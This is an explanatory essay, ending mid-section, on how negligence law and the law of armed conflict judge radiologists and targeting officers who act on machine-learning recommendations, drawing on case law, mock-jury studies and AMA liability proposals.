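# The Duty of Care in Military and Medical Decisions Based on Machine Recommendations

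## What the duty of care requires when a machine gives advice

The duty of care is the legal obligation to act with reasonable care towards people one may harm. Doctors owe it to their patients. Military commanders have a related duty to take constant care to spare civilians under the law of armed conflict, the treaties and custom that govern fighting. People in both professions now make some decisions with the help of machine recommendations. A machine recommendation is a finding, diagnosis, treatment, target or action that software proposes for a human to accept or reject. The human still bears the duty, although nobody can fully trace how the software arrived at its proposal.

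In the first of two invented cases, a radiologist is reading a chest scan near the end of a long list. The hospital's software has drawn a box round a small spot in the left lung and printed 0.83 beside it. On her own, she would probably have taken the spot for an old scar. She looks again, cannot rule out a tumour, and recommends a biopsy. The needle collapses the patient's lung, and the spot turns out to be a scar.

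A targeting officer is looking at a building on a screen. Software that combines phone data, vehicle movements and drone pictures has nominated it as a weapons store, with a score of 0.83. The latest picture is two days old, so it doesn't show that two families moved in yesterday. The commander wants an answer within twenty minutes. The officer finds nothing that contradicts the nomination and recommends a strike, which the commander orders.

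Both recommendations were wrong, and people were harmed because the radiologist and the officer accepted them. That does not settle whether either of them was careless.

### How a learning system produces a recommendation

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A program for lung scans might have a rule to mark any round spot wider than eight millimetres, and a doctor who thought that limit too generous could find the rule in the code and object to it.

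A learning system is software whose developers fit its behaviour to data. To train one to find tumours, they might take a hundred thousand old scans on which doctors have already marked the tumours, and run them through a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. The output is worthless at first, but after each batch of scans an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to bring the output a little closer to the doctors' answers. The developers let this run until the errors stop shrinking. They then test the finished system on scans that were not used in training and count its correct and incorrect answers. They need fresh scans because a system can do very well on its training cases merely by fitting their peculiarities.

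The output is usually a score, often between 0 and 1. A score of 0.83 means an 83 per cent chance of a tumour only if someone has compared the scores with what doctors later found and the two agree. Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software draws its box. In a made-up example, a test uses 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a tumour. With the threshold at 0.5, the software marks 90 of the tumours and 180 of the 900 healthy scans. With the threshold at 0.8, it marks only 45 healthy scans but finds only 70 tumours. Neither threshold is the correct one, because the lower leads to more needless biopsies and the higher to more missed cancers. The radiologist who sees a box on her screen is working with a threshold that somebody else chose, perhaps years earlier. So is the officer, and a low threshold gives him a longer list of buildings, with more homes among them.

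She could open the system's file and read the millions of numbers in it, but this would not let her check its reasoning. No single number stands for the width of a spot or the ragged edge of a scar, and the numbers produce a score only in combination. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law, included this difficulty in its working definition of AI. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's note on the taskforce's draft, lists three features of AI: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output.

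Armed forces have long used computerised advice. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) trace the present debate to newer statistical methods, which can combine many sources of data at once. Systems that use these methods tend to fail on tasks or in surroundings their designers did not have in mind. They need data of a quality that a battlefield may not supply, and an enemy can deliberately corrupt that data. The failures are often hard to predict or notice, and some are discovered only after serious harm.

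Human intuition about what is hard and what is easy is not much help either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose systems that answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. A tool that marks lung scans is much narrower, so the finding does not transfer directly. Still, a doctor who has seen any learning system get a difficult case right should be slow to assume that it will get the next simple one right.

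### The four elements of negligence

A patient who wants compensation for careless treatment sues in negligence and must prove every element of the claim. There are usually four: duty, breach, causation and damage, though courts have split the claim into anything from two to five, according to UBC Wiki, a reference site of the University of British Columbia.

In medicine, duty and damage are rarely in dispute. A clinician owes care to an existing patient. *It's not my fault although it might be*, an article on liability in chiropractic practice, explains that the law recognises bodily injury, psychological injury and financial loss as harm. The radiologist owed the patient care, and the patient's collapsed lung is a bodily injury.

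Most of the argument is about breach. The patient must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care, the level of conduct against which a court measures a decision. Here, that is the conduct of a reasonably competent radiologist. Countries differ in who decides whether the radiologist met the standard. In the United States, a lay jury commonly hears rival experts hired by the two sides and reaches its own conclusion. German judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* and note that both countries ask what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available.

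Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the conduct in question (the "but for" test) and that the harm was foreseeable. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* gives the example of a patient who has a breast reduction and suffers malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs. The reaction would not have happened without the operation, so the case passes the "but for" test, but the surgeon could not necessarily have predicted it.

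For the radiologist, the "but for" test compares what she did with what a careful colleague would have done. If the colleague would have weighed the box properly and sent the patient for the same biopsy, any carelessness on her part made no difference. The claimant has to establish what would probably have happened with reasonable care. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that this may be difficult when it is hard to replicate what the tool would have produced if used properly. If the hospital has replaced the software since the scan, for instance, the old version may no longer be available to run.

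The requirement of damage matters most when carelessness happens to cause no harm. Suppose the radiologist had accepted the box without looking at the scan, and the spot had been an early tumour. Surgeons remove it and the patient recovers. Her conduct was about as careless as it could be, but the patient has no claim. VCU Libraries' *20.3 Negligence Torts*, a university textbook chapter, gives the example of a careless worker whose bucket of paint falls on his own car. Nobody else is injured, so nobody can sue. But a radiologist who works that way will sooner or later accept a box that is wrong.

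### Judgment on what was knowable at the time

The classic English authority on the opposite case, in which a careful person gets a bad result, is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In October 1947, two men having minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield each received a spinal anaesthetic from a glass ampoule. The hospital kept its ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, to prevent infection. Dr Graham, the anaesthetist, knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous, so he examined every ampoule for cracks, but the cracks in these two were too fine to see. Phenol had seeped in, and both men were left paralysed from the waist down.

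A strong dye in the phenol would have exposed the leak. Some hospitals already used one, and Dr Graham could have had it added by asking a nurse. The judges still found no negligence, because he had never heard of the dye as a precaution and competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know that liquid could pass through a crack too small to see. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to the danger in 1951. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," but added that a hospital which carried on in the same way after the textbook's warning could hardly complain if a court found it negligent.

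Under the duty of care, knowledge includes what a person ought to have known, so ignorance alone is no defence. Continental European law follows a similar rule. *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Human Genetics, explains that a claim requires fault, damage and a causal link, and that the judge assesses the care by the medical knowledge at the date of the damage.

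A fault in a learning system can resemble the invisible crack, since the user may inspect everything she can and still miss the defect. But the comparison gives a defendant limited help, because Dr Graham's profession did not know that this kind of danger existed. Nobody who uses a learning system in 2026 can plausibly say that, since the general weaknesses are, as Blanchard and Bruun put it, well documented. The particular fault may still be unknowable, for example that this system gives old scars of a certain shape too high a score. A court would then want to know what the radiologist could have learned from the supplier's warnings, the hospital's own experience with the tool, or a close look at the scan.

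English lawyers expect the courts to reason along these lines. The taskforce's final statement on harm from AI, published in July 2026, centrally concludes that existing doctrines are generally flexible enough, though the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement is not legally binding. On Clyde & Co's reading, if a professional does not understand the tool well enough, the claimant can argue that reasonable care was impossible. If a clinician used the tool reasonably but the output was wrong, the defence will argue that the claim fails because there was no breach.

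The patient may then have nobody to sue successfully. The software has no legal personality, so it cannot be sued. The patient could sue the developer, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the British statute on defective products, does not clearly cover software that is not part of a physical device. The two men in Chesterfield also received no compensation. Denning thought that was hard but right, because doctors who had to pay for everything that goes wrong would think more of their own safety than of their patients.

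It is unclear how well real decision-makers can separate a bad outcome from bad conduct. Tacconelli and colleagues gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a story in which a doctor consulted an AI system about a cancer patient's chemotherapy dose. The story had several versions, and the patient was harmed in all of them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. Average ratings ranged from 4.73 to just over 6, above the midpoint of 4 in every group and version, so harm alone did not lead people to condemn the doctor. The study can't show how much the harm lowered the ratings, because it had no version in which the patient was unharmed.

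### The military duty

The targeting officer works with a decision-support system, software that gives recommendations or processed information while a human makes the final decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Whether a system is one or the other depends partly on its settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode in which the operator decides to engage and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system engages targets on its own.

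The officer's duty comes chiefly from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to verify a target and limit civilian harm. The standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time, so hindsight is excluded much as it was in the Chesterfield case. Damage plays a different role, however, because an officer who passes on a nomination unread has failed in his duty even if the building is full of rockets, although such a strike is unlikely to be investigated.

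Enforcement differs more. States must investigate and repress violations, which they do through military discipline and criminal courts, and they answer to one another for breaches. The families in the building rarely have a civil claim of their own. In the United States, for example, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for negligence but excludes claims that arise from combatant activities in wartime. A criminal case against the officer generally requires more than carelessness. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and lawyers dispute how far recklessness is enough. An officer who trusted a score carelessly but in good faith may therefore have helped his state break the law without committing a crime himself. Criminal law also applies to medicine, but it plays a small role. *COVID-19 Vaccination and Medical Liability*, a survey of 18 countries, describes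 charges of criminal negligence against American health workers as rare.

| | Radiologist | Targeting officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim care | One identified patient | Civilians in or near the target, whom the officer will probably never meet |
| Time available | Often minutes to days; less in an emergency | Days or weeks for a planned strike; minutes or less for a target that appears suddenly |
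| Feedback after an error | Biopsy results, later scans, the patient's complaints; a missed tumour may take years to show | Damage assessment, often from a distance; survivors' accounts may never reach the unit |
| Who enforces | The patient, through the civil courts; employers and professional regulators | The state, through discipline and criminal courts; other states |
| Degree of fault | Carelessness for compensation; criminal charges are rare | Failure to take feasible precautions for a breach by the state; usually intent or knowledge for a war crime |

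The row on feedback deserves the most attention for learning systems, because people find such a system's faults mainly by comparing its outputs with what turned out to be true. In Chesterfield, two patients could not move their legs, the hospital called in leading specialists, and the profession changed its habits. But people may learn nothing from an attack on a wrong target. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision-support software can also help assess the results of an attack. If that assessment uses the same data as the target's nomination, the original mistake could lead to a report that the strike succeeded. Speed adds to the problem, because a unit that attacks faster can hit more wrong buildings before anyone discovers the civilians in them.

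Whether the radiologist and the officer met their duty depends on what the law requires of a person in their position and what they could have learned from the records of how developers trained and tested the system. It also depends on how people behave when a screen shows them a score, given automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs), and on how much of the basis for a recommendation a human can understand before acting on it.

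## When the law treats a clinician's reliance as reasonable

Judges and jurors are not radiologists, so other doctors have to tell them what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done.

In the United States, the traditional test is whether a physician followed customary practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) quotes the rule that a physician must "exercise the skill and knowledge normally possessed" by other physicians. Experts for each side testify about local or national practice. Some states now ask what a "reasonable physician" would have done, which leaves jurors freer to find that a common practice was careless. Canadian courts also apply a reasonable physician standard. According to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, a review for health leaders, they consider specialty, training, setting and resources,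 so a family doctor in a remote clinic is not judged as if she had the resources of a teaching hospital.

English law gives the medical profession more say in what counts as reasonable care. In 1954 John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, received electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors gave relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs too risky. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

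The House of Lords limited this rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come to his bedside. The hospital admitted that she should have come, but argued that even if she had, she could properly have decided not to put a tube into his airway. An eminent expert agreed, and the Lords accepted his evidence. They added that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, but expected this to be rare.

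Under *Bolam*, the radiologist's defence depends on showing that respectable colleagues would also have recommended a biopsy for a spot they could not rule out. *Bolitho* matters more if she never looked at the scan. Perhaps half the radiologists in the country accept the software's boxes without checking them when they are busy, but a judge could still ask them for a logical reason to trust a score without knowing how often it is wrong. If the tool is new, the profession may not yet have a settled practice for an expert to describe. The law of armed conflict has no close counterpart to *Bolam*. No treaty gives a commander a defence merely because a respectable minority of commanders would have ordered the same strike.

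### Standard and non-standard advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019), a short article in the medical journal *JAMA*, sets out how American law would treat a doctor who uses AI. Its example is a patient with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses software to recommend a chemotherapy dose. There are eight possible cases, depending on whether the software recommends the standard dose or a non-standard one, whether its advice is correct for this patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

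| Software recommends | For this patient the advice is | Doctor | Patient | Likely legal result in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | correct | follows | unharmed | no liability |
| Standard dose | correct | rejects | harmed | liability |
| Standard dose | wrong | follows | harmed | no liability |
| Standard dose | wrong | rejects | unharmed | no liability |
| Non-standard dose | correct | follows | unharmed | no liability |
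| Non-standard dose | correct | rejects | harmed | no liability |
| Non-standard dose | wrong | follows | harmed | liability |
| Non-standard dose | wrong | rejects | unharmed | no liability |

Half of the combinations involve no harm, so there is nothing to sue over. In the other half, the doctor is liable if she gave a non-standard dose and not liable if she gave the standard one, regardless of what the software recommended. Following the software's advice to give a standard dose was safe because the law already protected doctors who gave that dose.

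A doctor cannot know when she decides whether the advice is correct for this patient, and this creates a perverse incentive. Suppose the software is right in eight out of ten cases in which it proposes a non-standard dose, and that every wrong dose harms the patient. A doctor who always follows it harms two patients in ten and can expect two lawsuits, while one who always refuses harms eight but can expect to win if any of them sue. Price and colleagues argued, in MedTech Dive's summary, that doctors might therefore use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, and that patients might lose the benefit of a system that outperforms a human.

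The table applies only while the standard dose remains customary. If most oncologists came to follow the software's individual doses, an expert witness could truthfully testify that competent doctors do so. Price and colleagues expected the law to change in two steps because tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) is conservative. In the passage HealthExec quotes, they predict that reliance on AI will probably become a defence for non-standard care well before courts hold doctors liable for rejecting its advice. Between those two steps, a doctor would be fairly safe whether they followed the AI's advice or rejected it.

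*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the use of medical AI as not yet customary and the failure to use it as not yet negligent. According to the review, a doctor may still be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong AI advice, or for disregarding available information after rejecting correct advice.

The table suits choosing a dose better than reading a scan, because guidelines can give a standard dose but not a standard reading of a particular spot in a particular lung. The profession can standardise the procedure, which involves looking at the whole scan, comparing it with earlier ones, and applying the guidelines on which spots need follow-up. A court would therefore look mainly at how the radiologist reached her reading. The targeting officer is in a similar position, since manuals cover how to check what a building contains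 but not the contents of a particular building.

### A colleague, a laboratory result or a drug label

Doctors have always relied on information they could not fully check, and courts have long judged whether that reliance was reasonable. Three familiar kinds of reliance resemble relying on a machine recommendation, each in a different way.

In the English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that a junior doctor had met his duty of care by asking a senior colleague to check his work. The junior was caring for a premature baby and put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which made the blood readings misleading, and the baby received too much oxygen. He had asked a senior registrar to check the catheter, but the registrar missed the mistake on the X-ray and was found negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on causation. The junior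 could rely on somebody who had trained for years, could explain his opinion, and owed the baby a duty of his own. Software owes the patient no duty, so if a radiologist is excused for relying on it, no second professional has to answer for the reading, although the hospital or the developer might.

A laboratory result is a closer comparison. A doctor who receives a potassium level relies on the laboratory to calibrate its machine. Her job is to interpret the number in light of the patient's condition and order another test if it makes no sense. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a review published in June 2026, likewise compares the negligent use of a flawed AI recommendation to misreading a diagnostic test. But a potassium test measures a defined substance, whereas software that scores lung spots for cancer has learned from a particular set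 of past cases. As the Canadian review points out, its accuracy depends on that set. If a patient is unlike those cases, the score may be badly wrong even though everything on the screen looks normal.

Doctors also prescribe drugs without seeing the trial data, relying on a label that sets out approved uses, doses and warnings. In *Mulder v Parke Davis* (1970), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a doctor who departs from a manufacturer's clear dosage instructions and warnings has to justify doing so. A court could treat a learning system's intended use (the purpose, users, patients and conditions for which its developers designed and tested it) in the same way. A radiologist who used software designed for adults on a child's scan would then have to justify that choice. The comparison has limits, because a drug stays the same after approval, while a developer can update software and a hospital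 can often change its threshold. Regulators also check less of the software, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees only software that legally counts as a medical device, which depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations.

In all three situations, the doctor may rely on the source until something gives her reason to doubt it. When the source is a colleague, that reason is often a weak explanation. The software gives the radiologist no explanation for its 0.83, so her reasons for doubt have to come from the scan, the patient's history, or what she knows about the software's errors.

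### When rejecting the advice might be negligent

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) makes the strongest claim about where the law could go. It argues that the standard of care rises with the tools available, so if software diagnoses a disease better than most doctors, competent practice will include using it. A doctor who then overrides it and turns out to be wrong will have chosen the less reliable method. Hospitals and insurers will notice that such doctors lose lawsuits, and doctors will stop overriding the software.

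A court can require a precaution before the profession adopts it. In *Helling v Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had not measured the pressure in her eyes earlier because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The Washington Supreme Court still held them negligent, since the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight. Other courts have rarely followed the decision, but a lawyer could make the same argument about software that costs a few dollars per scan and finds tumours that radiologists miss.

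Froomkin and colleagues feared that liability would push doctors out of diagnosis altogether, leaving fewer people able to notice a machine's mistakes and fewer independent diagnoses for training later systems. They proposed changing the law, if necessary, to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

A system can be more accurate than a doctor on average and still be wrong in many of the cases where they disagree. For example, if the software reads 920 of 1,000 scans correctly and the doctor reads 900, they might disagree on 100, with the software right on 60 and the doctor on 40. If she always deferred to the software, she would correct 60 mistakes and make 40 new ones, so she needs a reason to override it. She may have one, such as a five-year-old scan that shows the same spot and that the software never received. If the law treated every rejection of the software's reading as careless, she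 would learn to ignore the old scan.

Legislators also seem to want doctors to keep their own judgment. California enacted a law in 2026 that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools, according to *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, a review by the health policy organisation KFF. A court rule that punished clinicians for exercising that judgment would be hard to reconcile with this law.

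A weaker form of the negligent-rejection argument survives these replies and needs no new law. If a well-tested system marks a spot and the radiologist dismisses it without a second look, she has ignored relevant evidence, much as if she had left a laboratory report unopened. An English judge could easily find that illogical. If she looks again and records why she disagrees, she is not careless merely because the software performs better on average. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims, worries that courts won't make this distinction reliably. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports its warning that doctors risk an allegation of negligence if they reject good advice and could become the "liability sink" if they follow bad advice.

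### How lay people judge the doctor

When a jury decides a case, lay people's reactions matter as well as legal doctrine. Tobia and colleagues measured these reactions in March 2020, using the ovarian cancer case. They recruited a nationally representative sample of American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after exclusions for failed comprehension checks and other reasons. Each participant read one of four versions, which match the harmful combinations in the table above. The software recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was always harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

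Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 as part of the comparison with Germany described earlier. The average ratings below come from both studies, and a higher rating means the decision was judged more reasonable.

| Recommendation and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
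| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Lay people only partly agreed with the law as Price and colleagues described it, under which the two doctors who gave a non-standard dose would be judged most harshly. They were hard on the doctor who rejected standard advice. But in 2020 they were slightly more lenient towards a doctor who followed the software's advice to give five times the normal dose than towards one who rejected the same advice. By 2023 Americans rated those two about equally. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people give a doctor credit both for providing standard care and for following the software.

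The replication found the same pattern but a much smaller effect. Rejecting standard advice lowered a doctor's rating by 1.90 points in 2020 and by 0.71 in 2023. The later participants came from a different survey panel and answered a slightly different question, so it isn't clear whether Americans had become more tolerant of doctors who overrule software. The German physicians resemble the experts German courts rely on. They rated doctors who accepted the advice equally highly whether the dose was standard or not. But there were only 248 of them, all from academic hospitals.

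In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that AI software had also missed the abnormality, or that it had found it, and some of this second group also learned the software's error rate. The percentages come from *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

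| What participants read | Brain bleed: sided with patient (652 people) | Lung cancer: sided with patient (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the software correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, blame for the radiologist rose by 16.6 percentage points in the brain case and 13.5 in the cancer case. When the software missed it too, blame did not clearly fall. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls the added blame an "AI penalty", and Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal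 jeopardy* (Axios, 23 November 2026) covers the same study and gives the same 72.9 and 78.7 per cent.

Telling participants about false alarms removed the penalty in the brain case but reduced it by only 5.6 points in the cancer case. It is debatable whether the information should have helped the radiologist so much. If half of the alarms are false, a radiologist who sees one faces about an even chance of a bleed, which is a very good reason to look again before a colleague gives a blood-thinning drug. The participants may have taken "50 per cent wrong" to mean that the software was useless.

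Such rates also depend on the threshold. In the made-up test of 1,000 lung scans, two thirds of the alarms were false at the lower threshold and about 39 per cent at the higher one. A radiologist who dismissed a correct alarm might therefore look more or less careless to a jury depending on the threshold somebody else chose.

A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how often people side with the patient. All 282 participants read about a missed brain bleed that the software had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the software's result already on the screen, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when she had read it first without the software and then again with it. The second figure is close to the 56.3 per cent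 for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study. The experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the software's result, because the radiologist in the second scenario did both.

Unlike the radiologist in the opening example, these radiologists did not accept a false alarm, but the results suggest why she might do so. If she dismisses the box and the spot is cancer, a jury will hear that the machine flagged it. If she orders a needless biopsy, the patient will probably recover and never sue. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations that raise costs and make patients anxious.

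### Why mock juries do not predict verdicts

The participants in these experiments read a short text and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. A jury of twelve drawn from Bernstein's brain-bleed participants would start with about seven jurors siding with the patient if no AI was involved, and about nine if the software had raised a correct alarm. Deliberation might strengthen that early majority or undo it. A good defence expert could explain why competent radiologists ignore many alarms, but nobody has measured how much of the AI penalty would remain after such testimony.

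Most malpractice claims settle before trial. Lawyers consider what a jury would probably do when they settle, so jurors' attitudes can still affect the amounts, but a survey percentage cannot be converted into a sum of money. In England the survey results have even less bearing on verdicts, because judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

All the stories also included serious harm, so the experiments measured blame after harm and left out how likely the harm was. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is convinced that the software's standard advice will hurt her patient should reject it, even though accepting it may give her more legal protection. Rejecting it may prevent both the injury and the lawsuit.

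### Few decided cases

There is little case law to check any of this against. Tacconelli and colleagues, writing in September 2026, say they invented their case partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. Two months later, experts told Bettelheim that there were few precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Neither source mentions a judgment from 2025 or 2026 on whether a clinician acted reasonably in relying on a learning system.

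*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, Axios, 13 November 2026) describes a case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, concerning a death after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The ruling matters for who pays, but it does not establish how much checking by a doctor is enough.

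More cases are probably coming in England. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor. He also reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about the misuse of AI systems. Sokol advises that clinicians should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that the system produced it, and should write that reason down. If courts follow ordinary negligence principles, such a note will be valuable evidence, because without it a radiologist will have to reconstruct years later why she agreed with the system's recommendation.

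### Sharing liability, and the American Medical Association's proposal

A patient could also sue the radiologist's hospital or the tool's developer. The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and it may have been careless itself if it bought an unsuitable tool, set a poor threshold or gave the radiologist two minutes per scan. The developer may have known about a weakness and not disclosed it. However, a vendor may insist on an indemnification clause, under which the customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

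Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that lay people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because the doctor appears to control the technology. But she often has little control over it, since the hospital may require her to use the software and she may have no way to verify the data that went into it.

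The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, wants to change this by statute, under a policy its House of Delegates adopted on 9 November 2026. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its advice. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants protection for physicians who used a product as intended, and wants hospitals, insurers or vendors to be responsible if they require the use of a product that causes a harmful error. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

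The experiments give some support for protecting doctors who reject advice, because participants blamed those doctors more heavily. If a hospital makes a tool compulsory, it seems fair to hold the hospital responsible for that choice. But Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because outsiders find it hard to spot flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes new monitoring duties that take no account of a product's actual risk.

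One argument against a statutory shield for clinicians is that it could leave an injured patient without compensation. Suppose half of a product's alarms are false and the developer has disclosed this. A radiologist uses the product as intended and accepts a false alarm, and the resulting needle biopsy collapses the patient's lung. Because the product performed as described, it may not be defective, and the vendor may owe nothing. If the statute also protects the radiologist because she used the product as intended, the patient has no claim against either of them, even if the radiologist never looked at the scan. The drafters could exclude careless use, but courts would then have to decide again whether she took reasonable care.

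Legal protection for doctors who decline a machine's advice has a similar flaw. It would protect a doctor who dismissed the warning unread as well as one who looked again and found a good reason to disagree. It would also fit awkwardly with the AMA's own view of the doctor's role. In June 2026, its delegates adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). Patients who accept that physicians should have the final say can reasonably expect them to be accountable for how they use it.

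British lawyers have also been weighing product liability against negligence. Medical Protection wants reform because the gap in the Consumer Protection Act for software means a patient must prove fault to win a claim against the manufacturer. Phillips reports that European legislators are extending their product liability law to AI, and that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans a review. She also sets out the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's argument for negligence, which is that its flexibility lets a court consider what each party owed the patient and whether that party's failure caused the harm.

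The disclosure rule has the best evidence of any part of the AMA's policy. In the brain-bleed experiment, one sentence about false alarms removed the AI penalty without a court having to excuse anyone in advance. The same false-alarm figures would also help the radiologist decide how seriously to take the AI's box before any harm occurs.

The AMA has also published a principle that would divide liability without a blanket shield. Its October 2026 governance framework, described in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding, and it covers AI that performs clinical functions with some independence, but its principle is easy to apply to the lung scan. The radiologist would answer for how she read the scan, the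 hospital for the threshold and the length of her list, and the developer for any weakness it knew about and failed to disclose. An indemnification clause could still move the developer's share of the cost back to the hospital. The AMA's separate liability framework opposes such clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

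## What the law of armed conflict asks of a commander who relies on software

The treaties on armed conflict set out a targeting officer's duty in more detail than any statute does a radiologist's. Most of that duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, whose paragraphs roughly follow the order in which a headquarters prepares an attack.

### Article 57, step by step

The article first requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations, not only in attacks. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which defines operations as any movements, manoeuvres or other activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Collecting phone data and drone pictures for the officer's software would probably qualify, so the duty would apply before anyone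 nominates a building as a target.

The remaining duties concern attacks and mostly fall on "those who plan or decide upon" them. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, so the officer must check that the building is a weapons store. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. The officer might propose a smaller bomb or an attack at an hour when few people are nearby.

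The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. Attacking a genuine weapons store could therefore be unlawful if two families live in it. The rule does not contain the word "feasible", so a commander who expects excessive harm cannot use a lack of time or staff as an excuse.

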